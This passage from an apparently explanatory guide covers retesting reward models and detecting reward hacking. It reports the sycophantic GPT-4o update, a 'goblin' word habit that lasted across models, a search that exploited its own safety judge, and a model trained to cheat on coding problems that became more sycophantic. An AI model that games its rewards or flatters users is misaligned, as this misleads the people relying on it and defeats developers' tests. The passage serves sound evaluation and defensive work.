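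An automated search can also exploit its own judge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from Rainbow Teaming, a project that evolved prompts to make language models respond unsafely. The model that judged success began to misclassify safe responses as unsafe, and the search then favored prompts that caused this error. A developer should have people, or at least a judge not used in the search, confirm a sample of the exploits before training on them.

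### When to test again

A pass applies only to the conditions of the test, and several ordinary changes alter those conditions.

- **The policy.** A new policy may often do something that the old one almost never did. If it started out using the triple spaces described earlier in 1% of its answers, their 0.41-point reward could raise that to about 37% at the optimum.
- **The prompts.** With the reward model that Yu and colleagues studied, the fall from peak accuracy to accuracy at N = 512 was 7.7 points on school mathematics but 15.6 points on a set of varied reasoning tasks, where accuracy ended at 1.7%. New tasks can also bring back old habits. When Beigi and colleagues trained their Hacker only to cheat on coding problems, its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing in its training rewarded agreement.
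- **The language.** Reward models can be less accurate on translated responses, as LeVine and colleagues found, and a length or hedging test in English says little about answers in Korean, where both features take different forms.
- **The reward scale.** If every score doubles, the preference rates stay the same, but a gap that multiplied the odds of long answers by 1.5 now multiplies them by 2.25.
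- **The amount of optimization.** A developer who tested up to N = 256, or for 300 training steps, has no result for larger amounts.

A reward model also needs a new test when the language model it is built on is replaced. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found each reward model's highest-scoring one-token answers by testing every token in the vocabulary. Reward models built on Llama had systematically different values from those built on Gemma, and the differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data.

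Changes to the test can look like changes in the model. Singh changed only the code that extracts final answers from a language model's output, and the model's reported accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. When a judge or scoring script changes, the developer should retest the old reward model with the new version before comparing results.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns that its margins don't limit how much effects too small for any one test to catch can add up over time. If a developer compares each reward model only with the one before it and allows three points of drift each time, five updates could add up to 15 points. Comparing every version with the same fixed target prevents this.

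### What deployed models have shown

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, described at the start, is the best-documented case of a change in rewards that got past a laboratory's tests. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that the update combined a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

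The offline evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do better on the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching this failure.

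Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were not looking for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to add sycophancy to its deployment tests.

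By the standards above, the combined model should have been retested after a reward signal was added, with agreement as one of the untargeted features tested. Testing each change separately couldn't have shown how the changes would interact.

The closest published case from 2026 is also OpenAI's: the goblin habit described earlier, which was harmless but lasted through several models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and no evaluation detected the increase. OpenAI noticed it only because users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher asked for the word to be included in the investigation.

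Removing the reward did not end the habit at once. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and it removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. A developer who repairs a reward model should therefore also search any training data written by policies trained with the old one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that every report of reward hacking state whether the behavior persists after the developer closes the loophole.

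A developer who no longer has the reward model can still investigate what a policy learned from it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set in which the other answers come from the policy before training. To do this well, the network has to score answers roughly as the original reward did. In the paper's experiments, its scores correlated at 0.89 or higher with the true rewards. The method then splits each score into contributions from separate features and flags the features whose contributions are unusually large in known examples of reward hacking. Because it depends on known examples, the method is better at confirming that an old shortcut has returned than at discovering a new one.
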